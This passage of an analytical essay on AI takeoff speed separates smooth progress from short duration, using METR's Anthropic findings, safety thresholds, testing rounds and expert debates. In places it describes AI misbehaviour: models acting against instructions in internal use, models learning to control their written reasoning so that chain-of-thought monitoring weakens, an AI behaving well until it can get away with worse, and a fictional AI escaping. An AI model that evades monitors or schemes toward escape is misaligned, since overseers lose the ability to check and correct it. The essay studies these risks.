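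The tests may also overstate how well AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares test results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, AI would improve just as fast at real work, but about two years behind the tests. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. That would mean a slower pace on real work, which matters more for takeoff than a fixed delay. But the comparison covers only a few months and includes little or no data from Anthropic, and its test horizons are estimates.

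### Points, hours and straight lines

The choice of scale affects how these trends look. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year and time horizons double every 129 days, each doubling corresponds to about 5 points, so the same progress is a straight line in points and an ever-steeper curve in hours. The size of a point is also arbitrary. When Epoch AI described the method behind the index, it used a scale on which the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Those two models are 12.4 points apart on the published index.

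Whether progress jumps doesn't depend on whether it is measured in points or hours. A sudden change of pace also appears on both scales, because converting points to hours multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor. But comparisons of pace between whole periods do depend on the scale. If AI gains the same number of points every year, a chart in hours shows its progress speeding up.

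The way people build tests could also straighten the line. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that people who write tests react to the latest models, and people who train models react to the tests. An index made from such tests may tend to form a straight line however AI's underlying abilities change.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with clear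 instructions and a clear test of success.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes METR's analysis, which used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or the company tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

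Even the central estimate is consistent with either a change of pace or a one-off step. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a line of models larger than its earlier ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that Mythos was a one-off step and progress otherwise kept its old pace, because those scores continue along a steeper line. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that view.

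A mixture of a one-time jump and a lasting speedup also fits the data. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still about 1.6 times as steep as before. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start helping with research raised this to 1.7. In both versions, the lasting speedup is smaller than METR's estimate, and some of the past year's gain won't repeat. The evidence for at least some lasting speedup is fairly good, but with so few models and such wide error bars, nobody can say exactly how much of the gain came from the jump.

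### What caused the speedup

A research feedback loop should keep accelerating until something slows it down, while a single improvement in training methods might raise the pace once and leave it there. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

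*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the combined frontier is not moving at four times its original pace. Anthropic may simply have been late to benefit from the method behind OpenAI's reasoning models, which trains models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because they weren't good enough yet.

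This would explain the timing of Anthropic's speedup without any feedback loop, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at the start. It doesn't show that AI is contributing little now. METR had further reasons for its 80% guess, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic also redacted evidence on the other side, including an explanation other than AI that one of its researchers favoured, according to a passage from METR's report quoted by dprkay.

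Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI did double the pace of progress, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

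The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour mattered three times as much as experiments, the same argument would give 2.5 to 4.3 times as much labour before the adjustment for harder ideas.

Coding data gives a lower figure, though it covers an earlier period and only part of the work. Contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculates that this implies researchers got more than twice as much done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In one standard economic model, if coding used to take half of their time, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Any help with the other half would increase output further.

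Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, Decrypt reported in October 2026. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

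These statements can both be true. Cotra points out that as research gets harder, AI must contribute more and more just to keep progress at a new, faster pace. A company whose pace hasn't changed could likewise need more and more from AI just to maintain it. A steady index is evidence against a faster overall pace, but it doesn't show that AI is contributing little.

AI still can't do some of the most important research on its own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew the human method. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most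 important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

This is compatible with a doubled pace, since AI can write code and run experiments for people who still have the best ideas. It also means much of the possible speedup may still be ahead. If a later model learns to invent good methods, the pace could rise again, gradually or all at once.

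### Safety thresholds based on pace

Smooth progress can be dangerously fast, so a company that watched only for jumps could miss the danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company should respond to growing risks, therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI's automation of research rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

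In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. In that version, the company gave a best guess of slightly under two and suspected that this was an overestimate, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up 1.97 times, which no available measurement is precise enough to distinguish from 2.

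METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

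Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is too little to meet a rule requiring AI alone to double the pace, but a rule requiring only a doubled pace and a plausible link to AI might already apply.

OpenAI has used a pace threshold too. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework treated self-improvement as a critical risk if, among other possibilities, AI could bring about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Requiring a sustained pace matters because a one-off jump can make a whole year's average look fast. If the index in the opening example gains 15 points overnight and then rises at its old pace of 15 points a year, it gains 30 points that year and passes a simple test for doubled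 progress, even though its pace after the jump is no faster than before.

### Why a smooth record gives no end date

Even exact measurements of past progress would not show how long a takeoff will last, because nobody knows what score on these indexes corresponds to superintelligence or whether the pace will change on the way there. Suppose superintelligence is 100 points above today's best model and AI progresses toward it without any jumps. At 14 points a year, reaching it would take about seven years. At 29 points a year, roughly the recent pace on Anthropic's index, it would take three and a half years. If the pace started at 29 points a year and doubled smoothly every year, it would take 21 months.

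The two faster paths would be hard to tell apart at first, differing by less than one point after three months and less than three points after six. Both differences are smaller than the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which runs from 158.7 to 164.4. On the path where the pace keeps doubling, more than a quarter of the time to superintelligence would have passed before a typical score could reveal it.

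METR looked for that kind of acceleration in its time horizons. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. But those models came out before AI was doing much AI research, so the result is a poor guide to what happens once it does.

The history of world output shows that growth can change pace a lot with few abrupt breaks. Besides the two ancient exceptions to Christiano's doubling rule, AI Impacts found only one period that came close to breaking it. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. AI Impacts doesn't count this case because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then declined, so part of the later growth was a recovery.

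Progress in single technologies has been less smooth. Explosives improved smoothly before nuclear weapons, but no one could have predicted the leap from that trend. The steady rise in AI test scores is some evidence that the next release will be only a little better than the last, but it can't rule out a similar leap.

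## What smoothness offers and what only time offers

People often prefer a "slow" takeoff because they think it would leave time to prepare. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives several reasons to care about speed. In a faster takeoff, people have less time to respond to clear evidence of danger, and researchers have less time to work on AI that resembles the dangerous systems but can't yet cause a catastrophe. Progress also has less time to spread around the world, so one company or country is more likely to dominate.

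Some benefits credited to a "slow" takeoff come from smoothness and others from duration. The benefits that remain in the compressed world, where the same AI systems arrive a hundred times faster, come from smoothness.

When progress is gradual but fast, people can still forecast how good the next system will be, but not when it will arrive. Every dangerous system has a slightly weaker predecessor that resembles it. Small failures tend to come before large ones, except where an AI has a reason to behave well until it can get away with something worse.

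Fast progress, even when it is smooth, leaves too little time for anything that takes months or years. By the time a six-month experiment ends, the AI it was meant to protect people from is long out of date. Parliaments still need years to pass laws, universities need years to train researchers, and institutions adapt mostly by trial and error. Forethought imagines the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

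OpenAI's safety strategy relies heavily on smoothness. The company used to expect AGI to arrive at a single, sudden moment, and it initially withheld GPT-2, a weak early model, partly for that reason. *How we think about safety and alignment* now describes AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and says the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It warns that these lessons are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complained in *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* that OpenAI was unclear about how fast it expected AGI to develop. The complaint is fair, because learning from the current system takes time, and smooth progress may still be too fast to allow it.

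### Fifty-three rounds of repairs or four

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company learned from a model built for very long tasks. During limited internal use, the model acted in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to keep following instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can halt a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

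Suppose every such round of testing, repair and retesting takes three months. Meanwhile, the AI's software becomes about a thousand times as efficient, following one of the three smooth curves from the discussion of the research feedback loop. The first doubling takes three months on all three curves. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last on one curve, the same time on another, and less time on the third.

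| Doublings | Time for the thousandfold gain | Complete rounds | AI's improvement during the first round | During the last complete round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 160 months | 53 | Twofold | 4% |
| Stay regular | 30 months | 10 | Twofold | Twofold |
| Speed up | 14 months | 4 | Twofold | 5.6-fold |

All three paths are smooth, but on the slowest path people can find a problem, fix it and check the fix 53 times before the thousandfold gain is complete. On the fastest path, they can do this only four times and are partway through a fifth.

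Speed also removes some of the apparent benefit of smoothness. On the fastest path, each day's AI closely resembles the previous day's, but the AI becomes 5.6 times as efficient during the fourth round. By the time the researchers finish repairing the version they started with, that version is no longer much like the one in use. The company could solve this by holding the AI at its current level until each round is over, but that would lengthen the takeoff.

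Hiring more people helps only partly. Separate teams can work on separate problems at the same time, but they can't retest a repair until it is finished. If the retest reveals a new fault, they need another round of repair and testing.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that one of the company's safety checks is gradually becoming less reliable. To help check whether its models have learned to behave as intended, OpenAI reads the reasoning they write out while working, but the models are getting better at controlling that reasoning and at solving problems without it. The decline has been gradual enough for OpenAI to notice, but the company still needs time to improve or replace the method. Pachocki thinks no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become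 common until companies agree on safety standards.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Smoothness doesn't prevent one company from pulling far ahead either. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. If efficiency doubles at regular intervals, the leader's software is always four times as efficient as the rival's. If the doublings slow down, the leader's software is 3.4 times as efficient when the rival sets out, but only 9% more efficient by the end of the rival's own thousandfold gain. If they speed up, the gap grows from almost fivefold to about ninetyfold, even though neither company's progress jumps and the rival stays six months behind.

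Kokotajlo compares a technological lead to the gap between two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he asks how long a lead would have to be to give someone a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of an advantage to take over the world. He thinks a 30-year lead was plausibly enough during and after the Industrial Revolution. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years.

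Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. But he didn't think it plausible that a single company could do the same.

However, leads may not last. In his review, Kokotajlo corrects his earlier argument, which overlooked that a lead measured in months tends to shrink as everyone speeds up. Suppose the leading company knows 60 things its rival doesn't, and the rival learns ten new things a month, which puts it six months behind. If public research then starts giving both companies 100 new ideas a month, the leader still knows 60 more things, but the rival can now learn that many in 18 days.

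To keep a six-month lead throughout a takeoff, the leader therefore has to make much of its progress itself and keep it secret. That might be easier once AI does the research, because millions of AIs could do research inside one company without publishing anything. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

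### Whether Monday's work still applies on Tuesday

Some people think smoothness provides most of the safety, because lessons from each system carry over to the next. The critic Clara Collier, for example, argued in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity will get more than one chance to make superintelligence safe if AI progress is continuous, even if it is also fairly fast. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, argue that there will be only one. MacAskill also sees great value in gradual progress, because people could first learn to control an AI slightly below human level, then use its help to control the next one, and so on.

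Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answers Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Harms agrees that going slowly helps, but points out that the safety work people do on Monday must still be relevant on Tuesday. Whether it is depends on how AI changes as well as how fast. If Tuesday's AI works on a different principle, Monday's work may be useless for it. Putting a year between Monday and Tuesday wouldn't make the old work useful, and would only give researchers time to develop something new.

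Harms also thinks Collier mistakes practice for extra attempts. If a weak AI tries to take over the world and fails, people may learn something useful, but they still have no experience with an AI that could succeed. Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. What engineers already know about spacecraft would help them deflect it, but they would still have only one chance.

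Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general receives only one new soldier a day. The army never grows suddenly, but one day it is large enough for a coup to succeed. Every earlier test of the general's loyalty took place when he would have lost if he rebelled.

Slowing the army's growth to one soldier a year would give the ruler more time for tests, but every test would have the same flaw. The extra time helps only if the ruler uses it for something else, such as learning to read the general's mind or raising a second army to defend himself. Bensinger thinks even mind-reading might not be enough. If the ruler stops the general from thinking about coups while the general is weak, that change still has to hold once the general is strong.

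The analogy is a good argument against relying on behavioural tests, but it doesn't show that researchers couldn't learn enough by other means. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that current work won't be enough, even with help from near-human AI and the extra time gained by controlling it. Whether that work is enough depends on how hard the problem is, which neither the smoothness nor the length of a takeoff determines.

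A gradual rise could also make people careless. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The test was an obvious point to stop and check. If AI improves a little with every release, no single release seems to call for such a check, and each harmless one makes the people who worried about it look alarmist. But if each of fifty releases has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 39%. The fifty releases are then safer than a single large jump in capability only if the jump has a more than 39% chance of causing a catastrophe.

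### How much time AI labour can replace

AI labour could increase the amount of safety research done each month. If a company has a million AI researchers, some of them can work on making the next system safe. A short takeoff might then contain as much safety work as a long one would at today's pace.

Early results are promising for problems with a measurable answer. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in April 2026, a weak model trained a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The aim was to close the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine Claude agents then raised this to 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder reported that the improvement did not carry over to a production model.

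In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had reduced ten known kinds of AI misbehaviour, including deception. It closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the models' safety scores and perfect scores. Claude's methods scored higher than those of 28 human specialists in AI safety, who each spent at most eight hours on the task. Unlike Claude, the specialists couldn't test and revise their methods, so the comparison partly measures the value of repeated testing.

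*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports these results, cautions that they may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also doesn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. That leaves Harms's question open, because Tuesday's model may have had a great deal of training that Monday's hadn't.

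The hardest work may be deciding whether the evidence for an AI's safety is good enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe. The plan relies on smoothness, in the hope that if the gap between generations is small enough, the current AI will be able to do the necessary research. But nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to use indirect tests and judge how much they prove. AI trained to win human approval may also make the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

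Adding more AI reviewers may not help much either. If ten reviewers each overlook a certain fault one time in ten, all ten will overlook it only once in ten billion reviews if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that here a company might deploy a dangerous AI before that happens.

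AI can't shorten every part of a three-month round. Suppose thinking and coding take one month, training takes another, and watching the model in limited use takes the third. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, a round takes 2.1 months. On the fastest of the three paths, the company can then complete six rounds instead of four, and at most seven even if the thinking and coding took no time.

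With enough computing power, AI researchers could still get far more out of each round by testing hundreds of possible repairs at once. They could also simulate some of the limited use. But they would have to wait three weeks to see a fault that appears only after a model has worked among real people for that long.

Laws and institutions are even harder to speed up. AI could draft a bill in minutes and summarise every objection to it, but legislators still have to understand it, bargain over it and vote. Officials then have to learn to enforce it. Forethought expects that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but that the speed of human thought and the schedules of institutions would still limit good decision-making.

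The time needed depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* works through a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Without new safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as a limit of roughly 1% allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, and the company could take another 12 months before a rival overtook it, so its deadline would be 30 months. If safety research were only half as productive, the halvings alone would take about 34 months, and the company couldn't meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

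AI that doubled the productivity of safety research would therefore be as useful in this scenario as doubling the time available for it. But time that nobody uses for safety research can make matters worse. An AI already in use can cause a catastrophe in any month, while training a stronger one adds a separate risk that doesn't depend on how long the company waits. If the company stops improving its AI for a year and uses all its computing power to serve customers, it adds a year of risk from the current AI without reducing the risk from training the next one.

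## How people talk past each other, and the wording proposed instead

Even experts who know that progress can be both smooth and fast misunderstand one another about it. One LessWrong commenter remembers people dismissing Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff as science fiction and recommending Christiano's "slow" one as the sensible alternative. The commenter used to reply that Christiano's version was like the Industrial Revolution but a hundred times faster. If the Industrial Revolution lasted about 150 years, a transition a hundred times faster would take about a year and a half.

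Companies' public statements can be ambiguous in the same way, and MIRI criticized OpenAI's safety strategy for this. Readers have to guess which meaning is intended, and the arguments below show how easily they get it wrong.

### Whether "continuous" means "slow"

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity will get only one chance to make superintelligence safe. Collier replied in *More Was Possible* (2025) that there will be more than one chance if AI progress is "slow and continuous, or even relatively fast and continuous". Harms objected in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Collier seemed to think continuous progress had to be slow and gradual. Harms pointed out that *AI 2027* forecasts an intelligence explosion by extending a path of AI progress that its forecasters considered predictable.

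Collier's sentence is a good defence against this charge because it mentions fast progress, and Harms had quoted it near the start of the essay. But other parts of the review support Harms. Collier defines "fast takeoff" as AI going "rapidly and sharply" from below human level to above it, which combines pace and shape in one term. When Yudkowsky denies that his arguments depend on fast takeoff, she answers that they need "some radical discontinuity". A three-week takeoff without a jump would be fast but not discontinuous.

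Collier also seems to have changed her wording. In the version Harms quotes, she gives the continuous progress of neural networks as a reason why an intelligence explosion isn't obvious. In the later version, she grants that progress has been fast and adds that it has followed fairly predictable laws.

In the comments under Harms's essay, she agreed that her wording had been inaccurate. Several of her drafts had tried to distinguish an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity, but she had settled on the most extreme wording. She still held to her main point, that the book's story made sense only if the first AGI differed radically from the systems before it. She thought gradual progress might make everything fine and that the book hadn't ruled this out, but she didn't claim that it would.

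Harms took Collier's argument to be partly about time. To put it in its strongest form, Harms compared it to a role-playing game in which players practise on weak enemies before they meet the final one, and assumed that smooth progress would give people some time with AI of roughly human intelligence. But AI could progress smoothly through that level too quickly for anyone to practise.

Mowshowitz made a different mistake in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) when he quoted Collier's "slow and continuous" but left out the half of the sentence about fast progress. He then correctly observed that people often confuse "slow" with "fast" in this debate, and that even the "slow" progress so far is remarkably fast. He expects plenty of clear warning signs, but effectively only one chance.

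Some of the dispute remains even when shape and duration are kept apart. Collier and her critics disagree about how big a step the book describes. In its story, a company lets an AI named Sable think overnight for sixteen hours, and Sable works out how to escape. Collier regards Sable's new abilities and desires as a radical break with earlier AI. One commenter replied that Sable has the same general abilities as before and is only better at using them. Another compared the story's engineering advances with those between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and rated the story at about the 80th percentile of strangeness given current trends. Bensinger, Harms's colleague at MIRI, says the overnight run was modelled on the behaviour of OpenAI's o3, and that steps of this size are common and add up to fairly smooth curves.

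Both sides could be right. An improvement of ordinary size can take an AI from just failing to escape to just succeeding. That improvement would have major consequences, even though it would look unremarkable on a chart of test scores.

They also disagree about whether there will be one decisive moment. Collier doubts that every superintelligence could take over the world, because some of the necessary work, such as biological engineering, may depend on slow experiments. She expects a huge range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but can't seize power alone, and thinks the outcome depends on what people do while AI is in that range.

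One reader extended this with an analogy to genetic engineering. If each generation of engineered humans were slightly smarter than the last, they would gradually rise to the top of companies and governments, and no particular generation would be "the superhuman" that society had to get right on the first try. Another reader answered that the book's argument concerns the first AI that people couldn't stop if its goals were wrong, no matter how it reached that point. A third thought people could lose control gradually too, with no warning when it became too late to correct course.

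The value of Collier's intermediate range depends on how quickly AI crosses it. Suppose AI has to double its software efficiency six times to cross the range, and each round of safety testing and repair takes three months. If efficiency doubles every three months, people can complete six rounds. If it doubles every two weeks, AI crosses the range in twelve weeks, before the first round is over. Collier's conclusion is reasonable if progress is continuous and slow, but if it is continuous and fast, she needs a further argument that the range is wide enough.

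### "No jumps" and "more slowly"

MacAskill's review of the same book, posted on X, led to a similar misunderstanding. The LessWrong question *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a passage in which he sees no good arguments for "highly discontinuous progress" and expects models to improve step by step. He complains that the book skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when a great deal of AI labour could go into making the next systems safe.

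Bensinger replied under the heading "AI progress without discontinuities", but opened with the question "what if AI progress goes more slowly?" In his summary, he treats "fast" and "choppy" progress as a single possibility. He argued that slower progress would help only as much as giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. He also took MacAskill to think that AI wouldn't speed up AI research much before the dangerous period.

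MacAskill answered that he expected "massive acceleration" and considered it the key challenge. His best guess is that once AI has fully automated AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. He conceded that this is less dramatic than some forecasts of ten or more years of progress in that year. But he gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger explosion than his best guess.

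His estimate is a pace, so it doesn't determine how long takeoff will last. Suppose the faster pace continued after the first year. If superintelligence is twelve years of progress beyond AGI at current rates, takeoff would last 2.4 to four years. If it is thirty years of progress beyond AGI, takeoff would last six to ten years. Any of these takeoffs could happen without a jump.

Bensinger's heading and opening question don't separate pace from shape, though he knew the difference. Elsewhere in the same reply, he describes MacAskill as expecting "continuous (but objectively pretty fast) improvement". He also treats whether feedback loops will speed up progress as a separate question, and thinks they will.

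He also has reasons to doubt that progress is smooth. He argues that trend lines tend to work for a few years, until something changes and a different line fits better. People can often find some measure that stayed smooth throughout, but only in hindsight. He also mentions that Christiano said in 2022 he might raise his probability of a "hard" takeoff to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics. Christiano then lost. The result is limited evidence of a jump, because AI could have reached that level in mathematics earlier than Christiano expected through either an abrupt leap or a series of small, quick improvements.

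Bensinger also mistook MacAskill's forecast of a gradual ramp-up to superintelligence for a proposal that the world build it as fast as possible. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, told Bensinger that MacAskill was criticising the book's argument, not recommending a race. MacAskill confirmed this and said he had written about the need to slow the explosion down. He does lean towards thinking that faster AI progress now would be mildly good, partly because an earlier start could stretch out the explosion. Bensinger added a note to his post admitting that he might have misunderstood.

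MacAskill and Bensinger both expect AI to accelerate its own development, but they disagree about whether safety work done along the way can be good enough. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on the timing and size of every step. MacAskill has put the existential risk from AI at 1–10%. Bensinger thinks a smooth takeoff improves the odds about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

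### Whether takeoff has already begun

In 2008 Yudkowsky used a chart of intelligence that placed a "village idiot" and Einstein very close together. In 2025 he acknowledged on X that he had underestimated the distance between them. Shlegeris wrote on LessWrong that he had long considered this the most obvious mistake Yudkowsky and his colleagues had made about how AI would develop.

Another LessWrong user, Adam Scholl, didn't see what the new evidence was. Scholl had understood the chart to mean that people differ little in intelligence compared with how far a mind could surpass them. Shlegeris apologised for having read it as a claim about how long AI would take to get from one level to the other. Yudkowsky then said that Shlegeris's original reading was correct, and that he himself had been wrong about how long it would take. The chart's axes were unlabelled, so readers couldn't tell whether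 a small gap meant a small difference between minds or a short time for AI to get from one to the other.

Yudkowsky added that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. Five years is short compared with 75, but in his debate with Hanson he had defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Scott Alexander illustrated a "hard takeoff" with an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. One person in the thread thought newcomers to the debate don't realise how short a time people used to mean by "fast".

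The thread then turned to whether recent AI progress was evidence for a "slow" takeoff. Scholl thought it was hardly evidence. Christiano had defined "slow" by how soon world output doubles, and no such doubling had begun, so takeoff apparently hadn't started and nobody could yet have observed its speed. Someone replied that takeoff had started, because AI, though not AGI, was better than most people in some areas and was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. Scholl answered that Christiano had expected AI to transform the world before it became extremely powerful, and that this transformation clearly hadn't happened. Scholl added that if takeoff had already begun, or if very powerful AI was only a few years away, this looked like what Christiano would call a "fast" takeoff.

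Scholl was talking about economic growth, while people who find the record reassuring usually mean that AI has improved without jumps. The record can support both views, because AI's abilities can rise smoothly even in a takeoff that is "fast" under Christiano's rule.

Another LessWrong commenter argues that the smooth record of AI progress is also weak evidence about how long takeoff will last, because humans did most of the research behind it. According to the commenter, nobody in the old debate expected sudden acceleration until AI was good enough at AI research to improve itself. The commenter was willing to bet at two to one against Christiano's prediction that a four-year doubling of output would come first, because AI was improving much faster than it was creating economic value.

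Someone replied to this comment that they doubted anything special would happen when AI went from doing 99.99% of a person's work to doing all of it. This is an argument against a jump, but a takeoff can be short without one. In Davidson's model, for example, research speeds up greatly well before AI can do all of it.

Two other people in Shlegeris's thread disagreed about the shape of recent progress. One pointed out that training takes a model from knowing nothing to roughly human level within months, after which each further advance needs years of new research. The other saw steady improvement as companies used more computing power. A third person suggested that the two agreed about the growth itself but were looking at different time spans. A model can improve rapidly during a single training run while successive models improve steadily over ten years.

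People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether takeoff has begun. METR found that Anthropic's pace has probably doubled, so someone who dates takeoff from when AI noticeably speeds up AI research could reasonably say it has begun, while someone who dates it from when world output begins to double within four years could say it hasn't.

### Replacements for "slow" and "fast"

Raemon wrote *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* out of frustration that people were still using the word this way after seven years. Policymakers were beginning to pay attention to AI, and Raemon feared they would base their strategies on a misunderstanding. Raemon offered to bet that the term would have real consequences. One reader was willing to bet that no president would use "slow takeoff" in a speech about where AI was heading. That reader might well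 win, but an adviser who uses the term can mislead a president even if it never appears in a speech.

Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or else "soft" and "hard", which people had used for longer and were less likely to mishear as "short". "Continuous" and "discontinuous" would also have been fine but had too many syllables to catch on. Raemon had started writing the same post three years earlier, but couldn't decide between the first two pairs and never published it.

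We can test the proposals on two of the takeoffs described earlier, both starting with AGI in 2030. In one, AI improves by small steps and superintelligence arrives in mid-2031. In the other, AI makes an enormous leap in 2033 but then stalls, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2053.

| Wording | Small steps, 2030 to mid-2031 | Huge leap, then a stall until 2053 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
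| Slow / fast | Either, depending on the sense | Either, depending on the sense | Mixes shape with duration |
| Smooth / sharp | Smooth | Sharp | Leaves out duration, and "smooth" sounds safe |
| Soft / hard | Soft if it means smooth, hard if it means quick | Hard if it means abrupt, soft if it means slow | Has the same ambiguity as slow / fast |
| Gradual / sudden | Gradual | Sudden | "Gradual" suggests plenty of time |
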